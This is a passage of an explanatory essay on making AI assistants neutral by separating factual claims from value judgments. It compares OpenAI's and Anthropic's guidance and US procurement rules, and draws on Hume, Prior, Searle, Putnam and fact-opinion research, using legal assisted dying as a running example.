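# Separating facts from values as a way to make AI answers neutral

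## What a facts-only answer is, and why developers want it

Separating facts from values is one way to keep an AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, neutral on questions that divide people. The assistant states the relevant facts, reports what various groups think, and lets the user decide. Developers want this behaviour mostly on moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich or legalise euthanasia. Both the idea and the doubts about it are much older than AI.

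A facts-only answer depends on separating two sorts of statement. A *factual claim* is a statement about how things are, were or will be, which evidence can support or undermine. "Oregon's assisted-dying law took effect in 1997" is a factual claim, and so is the false statement that it took effect in 1897. A *value judgment* is a statement that something is good, bad, right or wrong, or that people ought or ought not to do it, as in "a dying person ought to be free to choose when to die". The *fact-value distinction* is the view that these differ in kind and that neither reduces to the other. If the view is correct, statistics from Oregon can't show by themselves that other places should copy its law, because someone could accept every figure and still think it wrong to help a person die.

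Some factual claims are about values. *Assisted dying*, an article from the National University of Singapore's medical school, cites a 2024 study in Taiwan in which 82.6% of respondents supported legalising physician-assisted dying. An opponent of legalisation could repeat that figure without contradicting herself, and another survey could show it to be wrong. By reporting such claims, an assistant can discuss morality at length without making moral judgments. A *facts-only answer* is one meant to contain factual claims, including reports of what others value, but none of the assistant's own value judgments. An answer can fit this definition and still contain such judgments unintentionally.

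### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes the strategy in a rule headed "Assume an objective point of view". OpenAI says its models in use do not yet fully match the document.

The rule treats factual questions, matters of taste and moral questions differently. On factual questions, such as OpenAI's example of whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, rather than give the flat-earth view equal time. On matters of taste, such as a user's fondness for anchovy ice cream, the assistant should chat and respect the user's preference. On moral questions, such as OpenAI's example "Should euthanasia be legal?", it should generally give relevant context "without taking a stance", but it should call grave wrongs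 such as slavery wrong.

OpenAI lists laws, social norms and varying cultural perspectives as context for moral questions. These are all facts about what people permit or believe. The list doesn't mention facts about the effects of legalizing assisted dying, such as how many people use the law, who they are, and whether care for other dying patients gets better or worse. The list opens with "including", so the assistant may add such facts, and a user who is trying to make up her mind would probably want them.

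Under another clause, the assistant should avoid "subjective terms" on sensitive or controversial topics unless it is quoting or citing a specific source. It would not write in its own voice that a law lets patients "die with dignity", but it could write that supporters describe the law that way. Under a further clause, it should describe the significant views fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and divide its attention among them in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support".

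That last clause is harder to apply than it looks, because acceptance and evidential support are separate measures. On the shape of the Earth, they give the same result. On whether assisted dying should be legal, evidence can settle some of the premises but (if the fact-value distinction holds) not the conclusion, so an assistant has to rely largely on acceptance, and OpenAI does not say whose acceptance counts. Besides the Taiwanese figure, NUS Medicine cites a 2022 study in China in which 84.72% of almost 7,000 people favoured euthanasia, and a 2014 study in Malaysia in which a significant majority disagreed with "mercy killing/euthanasia". The three surveys used different terms, which may explain part of the gap between them. Even so, an assistant that allotted space by local opinion would write a different answer in Taipei than in Kuala Lumpur.

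In a neighbouring rule, "Don't have an agenda", OpenAI lists selective emphasis, omitting certain viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics as possible ways of steering the user. Elsewhere in the April 2025 text, it goes further and describes refusing to discuss a polarising topic as itself a form of agenda that favours the status quo.

In one of OpenAI's sample exchanges, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. In the answer that OpenAI marks as a violation, the assistant says that adoption "is often considered the better choice" and then lists reasons: fewer animals in shelters, less demand for breeding, and support for local rescue groups. Read literally, this is mostly a report of other people's opinion followed by claims about consequences, and the assistant never says that adoption *is* better. OpenAI still rejects the answer for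 its "overly moralistic tone", so the company already accepts that an answer can consist largely of factual claims and still push the user toward one choice.

The rule has changed a little since April 2025. In the October revision, OpenAI (2025) kept the treatment of factual, taste and moral questions word for word and made additions around it:

- When the assistant presents less mainstream cultural, religious or political traditions, it should supply cultural context and represent the group with respect. The accompanying example concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer reports that many communities value jirgas and that critics object to some of their rulings; the rejected one says that modern courts should probably replace them.
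- The assistant may explain that a theory or practice has no factual support, but it should not offer "blanket condemnation" or try to persuade the user.
- Where users expect objectivity, above all in ChatGPT itself, the assistant must not let third-party customisation introduce biases or omissions that would undermine their ability to form informed opinions.

The clause on condemnation brings the rule closer to a pure facts-only policy, because the assistant only reports the state of the evidence. The clause on respect moves it further from one, because respect is a value and people disagree about how much of it a given institution deserves. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record further revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither entry names a change to this rule, though both mention minor edits, and the August entry says OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported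 premises.

All of this is a default that a user or developer can override with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the approved reply to a user's question is a flat "No" followed by an argument. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. The company is stricter about its own products, and in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) it promises never to use system messages, the hidden instructions that frame a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity.

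### Anthropic's guidance and the US government's

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic reaches similar behaviour by comparing the model to judges, mediators and civil servants, who serve a public divided over morals and politics and keep their opinions to themselves at work. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Anthropic's post *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), which mainly presents a test for bias, sets out much the same aims and adds that Claude should describe each position in terms its holders would recognise as their own.

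OpenAI's rule depends on the kind of question, while Anthropic's guidance depends on why people disagree. Anthropic asks Claude to be reticent where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if that is unwelcome. For example, whether countries that legalise assisted dying tend to widen eligibility later is a factual question, so under OpenAI's rule the assistant should look for the best-supported answer. Under Anthropic's guidance, the assistant would first have to decide whether the evidence is clear, and might hold back if it is not.

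They also differ over what the assistant may say about itself. One of OpenAI's approved replies to "Do you believe in affirmative action?" begins "I don't have any opinions on that". Anthropic allows Claude to decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. "I have no opinion" is a factual claim about the assistant, and it is at least doubtful if the model favors the same side whenever someone presses it for an answer.

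In the United States, developers must also meet neutrality requirements to sell language models to federal agencies. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets two principles for these models. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan tools and bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in their outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued memo M-26-04, which tells agencies to write the principles into their contracts and gave them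 until March 2026 to update their procurement policies.

The two principles, being accurate about facts and keeping ideology out, match the fact-value distinction. But the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and calling a set of ideas a dogma is a value judgment. Supporters of those ideas would not accept the description as neutral. Anyone who writes a neutrality rule has to define what counts as a departure from neutrality, and their own values can influence that definition.

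### Two older models

Max Weber, the German sociologist, argued in the early twentieth century for a *value-free* social science. In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, he held that professors should not preach politics to students who have to sit and listen. They can instead tell students which means would achieve a given end, what side effects to expect, which deeper values a position commits them to, and which facts are awkward for their own party. Weber accepted that a scholar's values decide which questions seem worth asking, but he wanted to keep those values out of the findings. Wikipedia has a similar aim in its *neutral point of view* policy, which requires editors to represent the significant views published in reliable sources, fairly and in proportion, and neither to state opinions as facts nor to present facts as mere opinions. OpenAI's clause about significant views and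 reliable sources is worded much like this policy. Users of an AI assistant can argue back, as Weber's students could not. However, an assistant's slanted answer usually has only one reader, whereas thousands of people may notice and repair a slanted Wikipedia article.

### Which kind of neutrality

"Neutral" has several meanings, and the documents above use it in different senses. Political philosophers such as John Rawls distinguish neutrality of aim, procedure and effect. An assistant has *neutrality of aim* if neither it nor its developer intends to favour a side. It has *neutrality of procedure* if it follows rules that do not mention or prefer a side, such as requiring the same quality of evidence for claims that help either camp. It has *neutrality of effect* if its answers do not help one side more than the other. The executive order bans *intentionally* encoded judgments, so it is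 largely about aim. Wikipedia's policy is about procedure. People who complain that a chatbot is biased are often complaining about effect.

A facts-only answer cannot guarantee a neutral effect, because the relevant facts rarely support every side equally. Suppose a user opposes legalising assisted dying only because she believes it would oblige every doctor to take part. The assistant correctly tells her that the law under discussion lets doctors refuse, and she changes her mind. The answer stated only a true and relevant fact, yet it helped one side. To prevent that, the assistant would have had to hide or obscure the fact, which no developer's rule permits and which would wrong the user.

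A developer may sincerely intend a model to favour no side, but that intention is hard to prove. Readers can't see it in an answer, and a model can pick up leanings from its training data that nobody intended.

The strategy has most to offer on procedure. The rule "Include no value judgment of your own" applies to both sides alike, and an outsider can check an answer against it sentence by sentence. Another of OpenAI's requirements, that the factual parts of an answer should not vary with how the user phrases an objective question, also applies to both sides alike. But these rules offer only partial protection against bias, because an assistant could obey both and still mention only the facts that favour legalisation.

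Perfect neutrality is therefore out of reach. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* (Fisher and colleagues, 2025) argues that full political neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, because people disagree about what would count as neutral and because bias enters through the training data, the algorithms and the exchange with the user. The paper also draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) for the point that neutrality can be a matter of degree. If Raz is right, one answer can be more neutral than another even when neither is perfectly neutral, so a lack of perfect neutrality is a weak objection to any particular answer. Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for getting closer to neutrality, some of which apply to single answers and others to whole systems or to the range of AI products on offer.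 A facts-only answer is best understood as an approximation of neutrality.

### The case for the strategy

OpenAI's main argument for facts-only answers is respect for the user's own judgment. The company writes that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and personal identity, and that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". This argument has force when a user is still working out what she thinks about assisted dying, but less when she has thought it through and wants a frank second opinion, as she might from a friend. Respect for her judgment could then favour giving her one.

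Another argument for facts-only answers is that well-informed people who reason carefully still differ about how to weigh a patient's freedom against the protection of others, and more evidence would not bring them all to agree. OpenAI similarly writes in its 2026 account of the *Model Spec* that models often work where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and that intelligence alone does not show which trade-offs to make. There may still be a correct answer, but when people disagree in this way, a company would need some special authority to settle the matter for everyone, and it is hard to see where an AI developer would get it.

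Some people will not accept even a calm survey of perspectives as neutral. Someone who believes that assisted dying is the killing of vulnerable people will think the survey treats a grave wrong as one option among several. OpenAI admits that its principle may be controversial for this reason. The facts-only strategy itself rests on values, chiefly autonomy and tolerance, and its defenders do better to say so than to claim that it rests on none.

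The argument from disagreement is more pressing for AI assistants because of their scale. A doctor who tells her patients what she thinks about assisted dying reaches only those patients, and other doctors may tell theirs something different. OpenAI says hundreds of millions of people interact with its systems. If one assistant gave all of them the same opinion, it could shift public debate in a way no single doctor could, even if it influenced each person only slightly. Facts-only answers don't escape this problem, since an assistant that leaves out the same fact every time leaves it out for everyone.

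Users on both sides of a dispute also need to be able to trust the assistant's figures. An opponent of legalisation who has just heard the assistant argue for it has some reason to wonder whether it chose its statistics to support that conclusion. OpenAI describes objectivity and truthfulness as "anchors for trust and predictability", which is why only an explicit instruction can override them. Developers also want to protect themselves. One of the three goals at the head of the *Model Spec* is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational harm, and a chatbot with opinions on euthanasia is a reputational risk. That motive does not weaken the other arguments, but it gives a company a reason to prefer answers that look neutral, whether or not they are.

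### The running question

The question "Should assisted dying be legal?" is a good test of all this, because it is plainly moral and yet people on both sides lean heavily on facts. The term usually covers two practices. In euthanasia a clinician gives the patient a lethal drug; in assisted suicide the patient takes the drug himself. A first attempt at a facts-only answer might run:

> Assisted dying is legal in the Netherlands, Belgium, Canada and several US states, and illegal in most countries. The laws differ on whether the patient must be terminally ill and who administers the drug. Supporters argue that people should control the manner of their own death. Opponents argue that legalisation endangers vulnerable people and that doctors should not end lives. Surveys have found majority support in some countries and majority opposition in others.

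A facts-only answer contains no verdict, and most readers would probably consider it neutral. But its writer still had to make a series of decisions, each of which could have gone another way.

1. *Which statements are factual claims?* "Legalisation endangers vulnerable people" sounds like a prediction that evidence could test, but someone has to decide first who counts as vulnerable and what counts as danger.
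2. *Which claims are established well enough to state as fact?* The answer states the law in its own voice and attributes the claim about danger to opponents. If good evidence existed either way, attribution would understate it.
3. *Which words describe without evaluating?* Kim (2025), in *Euthanasia and Assisted Suicide Policies*, a handout for a talk on bioethics, mostly uses "EAS", for "euthanasia and/or physician assisted suicide", partly because it is the legal term in the places where most cases occur. "Assisted dying" is gentler. Some opponents maintain that "killing" is simply accurate.
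4. *Which facts belong in the answer?* The draft leaves out palliative care. Robert Twycross, a British palliative-care physician, would likely object: Twycross asks whether the usual framing of the question turns individual autonomy into a "trump card", and would rather ask whether any law could protect people who consider assisted dying because their care is inadequate.
5. *How should the answer present them?* Supporters come first in the draft. The Taiwanese survey could appear as 82.6% in favour, or as about one person in six not in favour.
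6. *Should the assistant withhold a judgment, make it conditional on the user's values, or give one?* The draft withholds. A user who asks a second time, and says that she is asking because her father is ill, may need something else.
7. *Does the finished answer still carry values that its writer did not notice?* Rereading it will not settle that, since the writer's own assumptions are the ones most likely to look like plain fact.

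## Sorting factual claims from value judgments

To draft a facts-only answer, an assistant must first decide which sentences are factual claims and which are value judgments. Much of the draft on assisted dying is easy to sort. "Assisted dying is legal in the Netherlands" is a factual claim, while "People should control the manner of their own death" would be a value judgment if the assistant said it in its own voice. But these labels are useful only if they mark a real difference, and philosophers have argued for almost three centuries about whether they do.

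### Hume's gap and Moore's question

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality shift without warning from saying what "is" or "is not" true of God or human affairs to saying what "ought" or "ought not" to be done. He thought that "ought" expressed a new relation, and that these writers owed readers a reason for a step that seemed "altogether inconceivable". Philosophers now use the name *Hume's Law* for the thesis that purely factual premises never entail an "ought".

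Suppose someone argues that the law ought to let doctors help some dying patients die because no treatment relieves their pain. The conclusion follows only with the added premise that the law ought to let people escape such pain with a doctor's help, which is a value judgment. Writing out the missing premise is a good way to find where a seemingly factual argument relies on a value judgment.

In *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (1989), Charles Pigden reads Hume's remark as a point about logic. The conclusion of a valid argument can't contain anything that isn't already in the premises, so an "ought" in the conclusion must come from an "ought" in the premises. On this reading, Hume's remark doesn't imply that moral judgments merely express feelings, and people who believe in moral truths can accept it too.

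The English philosopher G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), asked whether a definition could close the gap between facts and values. If "good" meant "pleasant", then a fact about pleasure would already be a fact about goodness. Moore tested any such definition by asking whether a thing that fits it is good. People can disagree about whether a pleasant thing is good. If the two words had the same meaning, the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore concluded that no factual description means the same as "good".

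This *open question argument* proves less than Moore wanted. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do, and Pigden points out that goodness might likewise be identical to some natural property. But sorting sentences depends on their meaning. If an assistant writes "legalisation would give most voters what they want", it has not said that legalisation would be good, and a reader may sensibly ask whether it would.

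### Prior's dilemma

The logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's Law in a 1949 book, then attacked it in a 1960 article using only elementary logic. Pigden (2025), in a review of Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment*, presents the attack as a pair of arguments.

**Argument A**
- The English drink tea.
- So either the English drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

**Argument B**
- The English do not drink tea.
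- Either the English drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid. In A, a true statement stays true when you attach "or" and anything you like. In B, the first premise rules out one half of the "either–or" sentence and so leaves the other half. (It doesn't matter that B's first premise is false, since an argument can be valid without having true premises.)

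If every sentence must be either factual or a value judgment, Hume's Law fails however we classify the "either–or" sentence. If it is a value judgment, A derives a value judgment from a fact about tea. If it is factual, B derives a value judgment from two factual premises.

Most people suspect a trick in A, and Pigden's 1989 article explains it. If we replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs", the argument remains valid, but nobody would think we had learned something about hedgehogs from a fact about tea. Pigden calls the moral phrase in A's conclusion *vacuous* because the argument would stay valid with any other phrase of the same grammatical type in its place.

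Pigden then proves that if a word appears in a valid argument's conclusion but not in its premises, replacing it with another word of the same grammatical type never makes the argument invalid. A logically valid argument holds whatever its non-logical words mean. If a replacement did make the argument invalid, there would be a possible situation in which the premises were true and the altered conclusion was false. Giving the original word the replacement's meaning would then make the original conclusion false in that situation, while the premises, which don't contain the word, would stay true. The original argument would therefore be invalid, which contradicts the assumption. So you can derive an "ought" from an "is", but only if the argument would still be valid with another such word in place of "ought".

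The proof assumes that "ought" is an ordinary word rather than a logical one like "not". Some logicians disagree and have built *deontic logics*, which give "ought" its own rules. In 1997 the philosopher Gerhard Schurz proved a similar result for many of these systems. If "ought" appears only in the conclusion of a valid argument, whatever the conclusion says ought to happen can be replaced with anything else, and the argument will still be valid. The fact about tea would equally support "or all New Zealanders ought to be pampered", so the argument gives no one a reason to do one thing rather than another.

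Russell's repair instead uses deontic logic, in which "X ought to happen" is true when X happens in every ideal world. She counts a sentence as descriptive if no change in which worlds are ideal could turn it from true to false, and she applies this test to an argument's premises as a group. B's premises fail because they can't both be true unless all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Her theorem makes an exception for arguments like A, whose premise makes the conclusion true no matter which worlds are ideal.

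A few factual claims may still entail conclusions about duty. If "ought" implies "can", as many philosophers believe, then "she cannot do it" entails "it is not the case that she ought to do it". Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objects on related grounds that Hume's Law is false as it stands, because "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* responds to such cases by limiting the law. These cases hardly matter for an assistant, because they concern what is impossible or unavoidable and don't help anyone choose between two laws that a parliament could pass.

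The practical lesson of Prior's arguments is to label clauses, rather than whole sentences, as factual or evaluative. Suppose an assistant writes "Either the safeguards are failing or parliament ought to extend the law", and two paragraphs later reports that the safeguards are not failing. Neither sentence plainly takes a side, but a reader who combines them can conclude that parliament ought to extend the law, as in argument B.

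### Searle's promise

These proofs concern logic alone. They leave open whether some factual word carries an "ought" in its meaning, in the way that "bachelor" carries "has no wife". The American philosopher John Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, thought that "promise" was such a word. He moved from a fact to an obligation in five steps:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
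2. In saying so, Jones made Smith a promise.
3. Jones put himself under an obligation to pay Smith.
4. Jones is under that obligation.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith.

Searle supplied the premises needed to connect the steps and argued that none of them was a moral principle. To get from step 1 to step 2, he added a fact about English usage and some facts about the occasion, such as that Jones was awake, sober and not acting in a play. Step 3 follows because promising, by definition, is putting oneself under an obligation. Steps 4 and 5 hold "other things being equal".

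James and Judith Thomson objected early on to the phrase "other things being equal", arguing that we can't tell whether other things are equal without deciding whether some other duty outweighs the promise. Searle already had an answer, which was to move the phrase into the conclusion, since "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay Smith" is still an "ought" statement.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare found a deeper problem, which Pigden develops at length in *Hume on Is and Ought*. Promising is an institution with rules, and a person can understand the rules without accepting them, as the radical writer William Godwin did in the 1790s. Godwin held that we ought to do a promised act if it is just and ought not to do it if it is unjust, so the promise itself adds nothing. His view is eccentric, but he plainly knew what a promise was. If so, the duty to keep promises isn't part of the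 meaning of "promise".

Pigden compares promising with duelling. In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, challenged the Earl of Winchelsea, who had publicly accused him of deceit and refused to apologise. The challenge put Winchelsea under an obligation to apologise or fight, so he ought to have done one or the other. This argument has the same steps as Searle's, yet few people today would accept that a challenge creates a moral duty to risk killing someone. The facts imply only that Winchelsea ought to have apologised or fought *according to the rules of duelling*. Likewise, the facts about Jones imply only that he ought to pay *according to the rules of promising*. To reach a moral duty, Searle needs the further premise that we ought to follow those rules, which is a value judgment.

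Searle's defence was that obligations require consent, and Winchelsea had never agreed to the challenge to a duel. Pigden replies that people throughout history have recognised obligations to parents and rulers without consenting to them. That seems right, and it leaves Searle with no way to distinguish promises from duels.

Searle had considered a related objection, that an anthropologist could go through the whole derivation while reporting only what the locals call promising and what they think Jones ought to do. He dismissed it because a detached version does not show that the ordinary version fails. Antony Flew, in *On Not Deriving 'Ought' from 'Is'*, answered that the values enter when a speaker stops reporting the institution of promising and starts using its words without reservation.

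An assistant writing a facts-only answer can report other people's rules without endorsing them, as an anthropologist does. It can say that under Oregon's law a second doctor must confirm the patient's diagnosis, because this "must" describes a legal rule. Without a named rule, readers will take "A doctor must respect a dying patient's wishes" as the assistant's own view of what doctors owe their patients. Searching a draft for "ought" and "must" is therefore a poor way to find value judgments. The writer has to work out whose rule each such word expresses and name the rule.

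### Putnam's distinction without a dichotomy

Flew defended the distinction between facts and values, but he didn't think every remark already belongs to one side. Following Karl Popper, he described the distinction as something people have to draw and insist on, often against habit. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam took the argument further in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002).

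Putnam's argument depends on the difference between a distinction and a *dichotomy*. A distinction can be useful without applying to every case, whereas a dichotomy must put each meaningful sentence in exactly one class. Putnam accepted that we can often usefully separate factual claims from value judgments. He rejected the view that every judgment is either a fact that science can test or an expression of preference that no one can rationally discuss. He pointed to thick terms such as "cruel", whose descriptive and evaluative parts he thought nobody could separate. He also argued that science itself depends on values.

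The values he meant were standards for good theories, such as simplicity, coherence and plausibility. In one of his examples, physicists preferred Einstein's theory of gravity to a rival by Alfred North Whitehead, although both fitted the observations then available. Decades passed before anyone found an observation that could decide between them. The physicists had judged Einstein's theory more reasonable, and calling a theory reasonable means saying that people ought to take it seriously. Any assistant that reports what "the best evidence" shows relies on the same kind of judgment.

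Schurz, in *Hypothetical value judgements*, replies that this is true but beside the point. These are *epistemic* values, which guide the search for truth, and neutrality only requires science to keep other values, such as wealth, power and prestige, out of the justification of its findings. For assisted dying this reply mostly works. A supporter and an opponent of legalisation can both want studies that are coherent and well supported, and neither gives up any ground by saying so. They may still differ over which evidence deserves more weight, for instance if one of them trusts the accounts of hospice nurses over official statistics. An assistant can't avoid choosing in such a case, but it can tell the user which kind of evidence it relied on. (Whether the costs of error bring moral values into science as well is a separate argument, which belongs with the question of when a claim is established.)

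If Putnam is right, an assistant can't promise answers free of all values, only answers that leave out its own moral and political judgments. It will also meet some sentences that can't be labeled as either factual claims or value judgments. But his argument doesn't make the clear cases less clear. "Oregon's law took effect in 1997" is a factual claim even though historians value coherent records, and "Parliament ought to pass the bill" is a value judgment.

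### If some moral claims are true

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks about them. On this view, an instruction to "state only the facts" doesn't exclude all value judgments. If it is true that slavery is wrong, then that is a fact, and the instruction lets an assistant state it. The instruction would also let an assistant say that the law ought to permit assisted dying, if that is true.

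The gap between "is" and "ought" that Hume's Law describes gives no reason to think that moral claims are neither true nor false. As Pigden notes in his 2025 review, Russell proves in the same way that claims about the past never entail substantive claims about the future. No one concludes from this that claims about the future are neither true nor false.

The better response is for the developer to restate the rule in terms of evidence instead of "fact", so that the assistant asserts only what evidence can settle. Schurz gives a reason to think that this would exclude most moral claims. He argues that moral experts comparable to astronomers could exist only if there were moral principles with real content that everyone accepts. He finds that the leading candidates either imply almost nothing about particular cases or are highly controversial. On justice, for example, some people think that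 wealth is fair if people earned it by merit with equal opportunities, while others think that fairness requires redistributing it anyway.

A realist can accept the restated rule, which means only that the assistant has no method that both sides would accept for showing what the truth is. The rule is consistent with there being a truth to find, and realists are right that disagreement doesn't show otherwise.

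A developer could instead base the rule on controversy, so that the assistant withholds claims that informed people dispute. Hardly anyone now defends slavery, so this rule would let the assistant condemn it, as OpenAI wants, whereas a rule about evidence would need a special exception. But a rule about controversy would also make the assistant withhold well-supported factual claims whenever enough informed people dispute them.

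An assistant does better to combine the two tests and withhold a verdict only if evidence cannot settle a question *and* informed people disagree about the answer. It can then say that the Earth is round, because evidence settles the question, and that slavery is wrong, because there is no serious dispute. It withholds a verdict on whether assisted dying should be legal. Someone still has to decide who counts as informed and how much disagreement is enough, and those decisions will sometimes be controversial too.

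### Mixed claims

Some claims look like ordinary findings but depend on a value judgment. The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls them *mixed claims* in "Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?" (2018). A mixed claim states an empirical relationship, such as cause and effect, but defining at least one of its terms requires a judgment about what is good or valuable.

Her main example is research on well-being. Suppose a study finds that parents of young children enjoy their days less than other adults do but rate their lives as more meaningful. Having children then lowers well-being if well-being means pleasure, but may raise it if well-being means a life that seems worthwhile to the person living it. More data won't settle which definition to use, because choosing one means deciding what makes a life go well, which is a value judgment.

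One way to handle a mixed claim is to delete the value-laden term and report only the measurement, such as a questionnaire score. Alexandrova doesn't recommend this as a general policy, because people want to know about well-being, which they can't learn from a bare score. She recommends that researchers disclose the value assumptions behind their measures, check whether those assumptions are controversial, and consult the people whom the research affects. An assistant can't consult those people mid-conversation, but it can disclose the assumption. If it writes "People who switched to part-time work reported higher life satisfaction," readers can decide whether life satisfaction is what they care about. Schurz similarly says that experts should spell out the values behind their advice so that users can check whether they share them.

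Claims that mix facts and values are common in arguments about assisted dying. Whether a law "works well", whether its safeguards are "adequate" and whether patients get "good" care at the end of life are all partly empirical questions, but evidence can't help answer them until someone chooses a standard. An assistant that treats these questions as purely factual will adopt a standard without saying so. If it treats them as pure value judgments, it will leave out evidence the user needs.

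### How well people and models sort

Readers are not very good at telling factual claims from opinions. In early 2018, Pew Research Center asked 5,035 American adults to classify five factual statements and five opinions from the news. A statement counted as factual if evidence could prove or disprove it, whether or not the respondent thought it was accurate. Only 26% classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35% classified all five opinions correctly. Most people got at least three right in each set, but someone guessing at random would get at least three right in a given set half the time.

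Respondents also tended to call a statement factual when it suited their party. Pew's list included the true statement that Barack Obama was born in the United States, which 89% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans classified as factual. Some of the others probably misread the task and answered "opinion" because they thought the statement was false, a common error in sorting.

The political scientists Matthew Mettler and Jeffery Mondak reported a similar test in 2024, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They gave 2,500 American adults twelve statements to classify, and 45.7% did no better than chance. People who knew more about politics did better. Many mistakes had a partisan pattern. The more people disliked the other party, the more likely they were to see their own side's claims as facts and the other side's as opinions.

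These scores may slightly exaggerate the problem, because the answer keys are debatable. Pew counted "Government is almost always wasteful and inefficient" as an opinion, but it looks much like a mixed claim, and a respondent thinking of measurable things such as budget overruns could reasonably have called it factual. Pew also asked about two statements that it considered borderline, including one saying that voter fraud had undermined the results of American elections, but left them out of the scores.

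The partisan pattern matters to developers who employ people to check an assistant's answers. A checker who favours assisted dying may read "the safeguards work" as fact, and one who opposes it may read "legalisation endangers vulnerable people" the same way. If both check the same answer, the sentences they disagree on deserve another look.

There is less evidence about language models. In the 2025 edition of CheckThat!, a yearly competition for systems that analyse news and online claims, one task was to decide whether sentences from news articles expressed their author's view or reported their subject objectively. Organisers scored the entries with macro F1, an average of accuracy-like scores for the two classes, on which 1 is perfect. The best entries scored about 0.8 in English. In Greek, for which the organisers supplied no training examples, the best score was 0.51, roughly what guessing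 would score.

That competition differs from Pew's test because a journalist's ironic tone can make a sentence subjective without making it a value judgment, and a neutrally worded sentence can still contain a mixed claim. Many of the entrants also used small models trained for this one task, so the results are weak evidence about how a current general-purpose assistant would sort its own sentences. A developer who wants to know would need to test the assistant directly and include mixed claims among the test sentences.

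### Sorting five sentences

A writer or evaluator can sort a draft with these steps.

1. Split each sentence into separate claims, paying attention to words such as "so", "or" and "because".
2. If a claim reports what someone thinks, label the report and not the opinion inside it.
3. If a claim says that someone must or ought to do something, ask whether it describes a stated rule, such as a law.
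4. Ask what evidence would lead both a supporter and an opponent of assisted dying to accept or reject the claim. If you can describe such evidence, the claim is factual, even if nobody has collected the evidence yet.
5. If the two could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the claim, ask why. If they disagree about what a term in an empirical claim should cover, and their values explain the disagreement, it is a mixed claim. If they disagree about what is good or what anyone ought to do, it is a value judgment.

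Here is how five sentences about assisted dying come out.

| Sentence | Label | What the writer should do |
|---|---|---|
| "In Oregon, a second doctor must confirm that the patient is terminally ill." | Factual claim about a legal rule | Keep it, and check it against the law |
| "Opponents say that doctors should not end lives." | Factual claim about what opponents believe | Keep the words "opponents say", since without them the sentence is a value judgment |
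| "Countries that legalise assisted dying later widen eligibility." | Factual claim, which may be false | Check how well the evidence supports it before stating it |
| "Legalisation endangers vulnerable people." | Mixed claim | Say who counts as vulnerable and what counts as danger |
| "Oregon has had its law since 1997, so other states have no good reason to wait." | Factual claim followed by a value judgment | Keep the first half and cut or attribute the second |

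The fourth sentence is the hardest to sort, and research on it shows how much the answer depends on the definition of "vulnerable." Margaret Battin and colleagues (2007) used data from Oregon and the Netherlands to examine whether people in groups often considered vulnerable were more likely than others to die with a physician's assistance. They found no evidence of higher risk for women, the elderly, the poor, people with disabilities or several other groups, except people with AIDS. Ilora Finlay and Rob George, two British palliative-care doctors, replied in 2011 that vulnerability doesn't follow such categories. In their view, it depends more on a patient's emotional state, personality and reaction to loss, so a wealthy, well-educated person can also be at risk.

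Finlay and George also disputed some of the findings, so part of the disagreement is about evidence. But part of it is about whom the law should worry about, and no table of death rates can settle that. An assistant could replace the four-word sentence with something like this:

Battin and colleagues found that poor and disabled people in Oregon and the Netherlands were no more likely than others to have an assisted death. Critics dispute some of the findings and think the study misses the patients most at risk, such as people who are depressed or struggling with a loss.

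The new version is much longer, and an answer that treated every mixed claim this way would be tiring to read. The longer treatment makes sense for claims that could change the user's mind. The writer can usually replace a minor claim with the plain measurement or leave it out.

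## Deciding when a claim is established enough to state as fact

A claim can be purely factual and still uncertain. "Legal assisted dying puts pressure on disabled people to end their lives" is a claim about what happens to people, once the writer defines "pressure". Evidence could support or undermine it, but so far the evidence is incomplete. An assistant has to choose whether to state such a claim as fact, hedge it or leave it out. Since the 1950s some philosophers of science have argued that this choice can't rest on evidence alone, because someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

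### Rudner's argument

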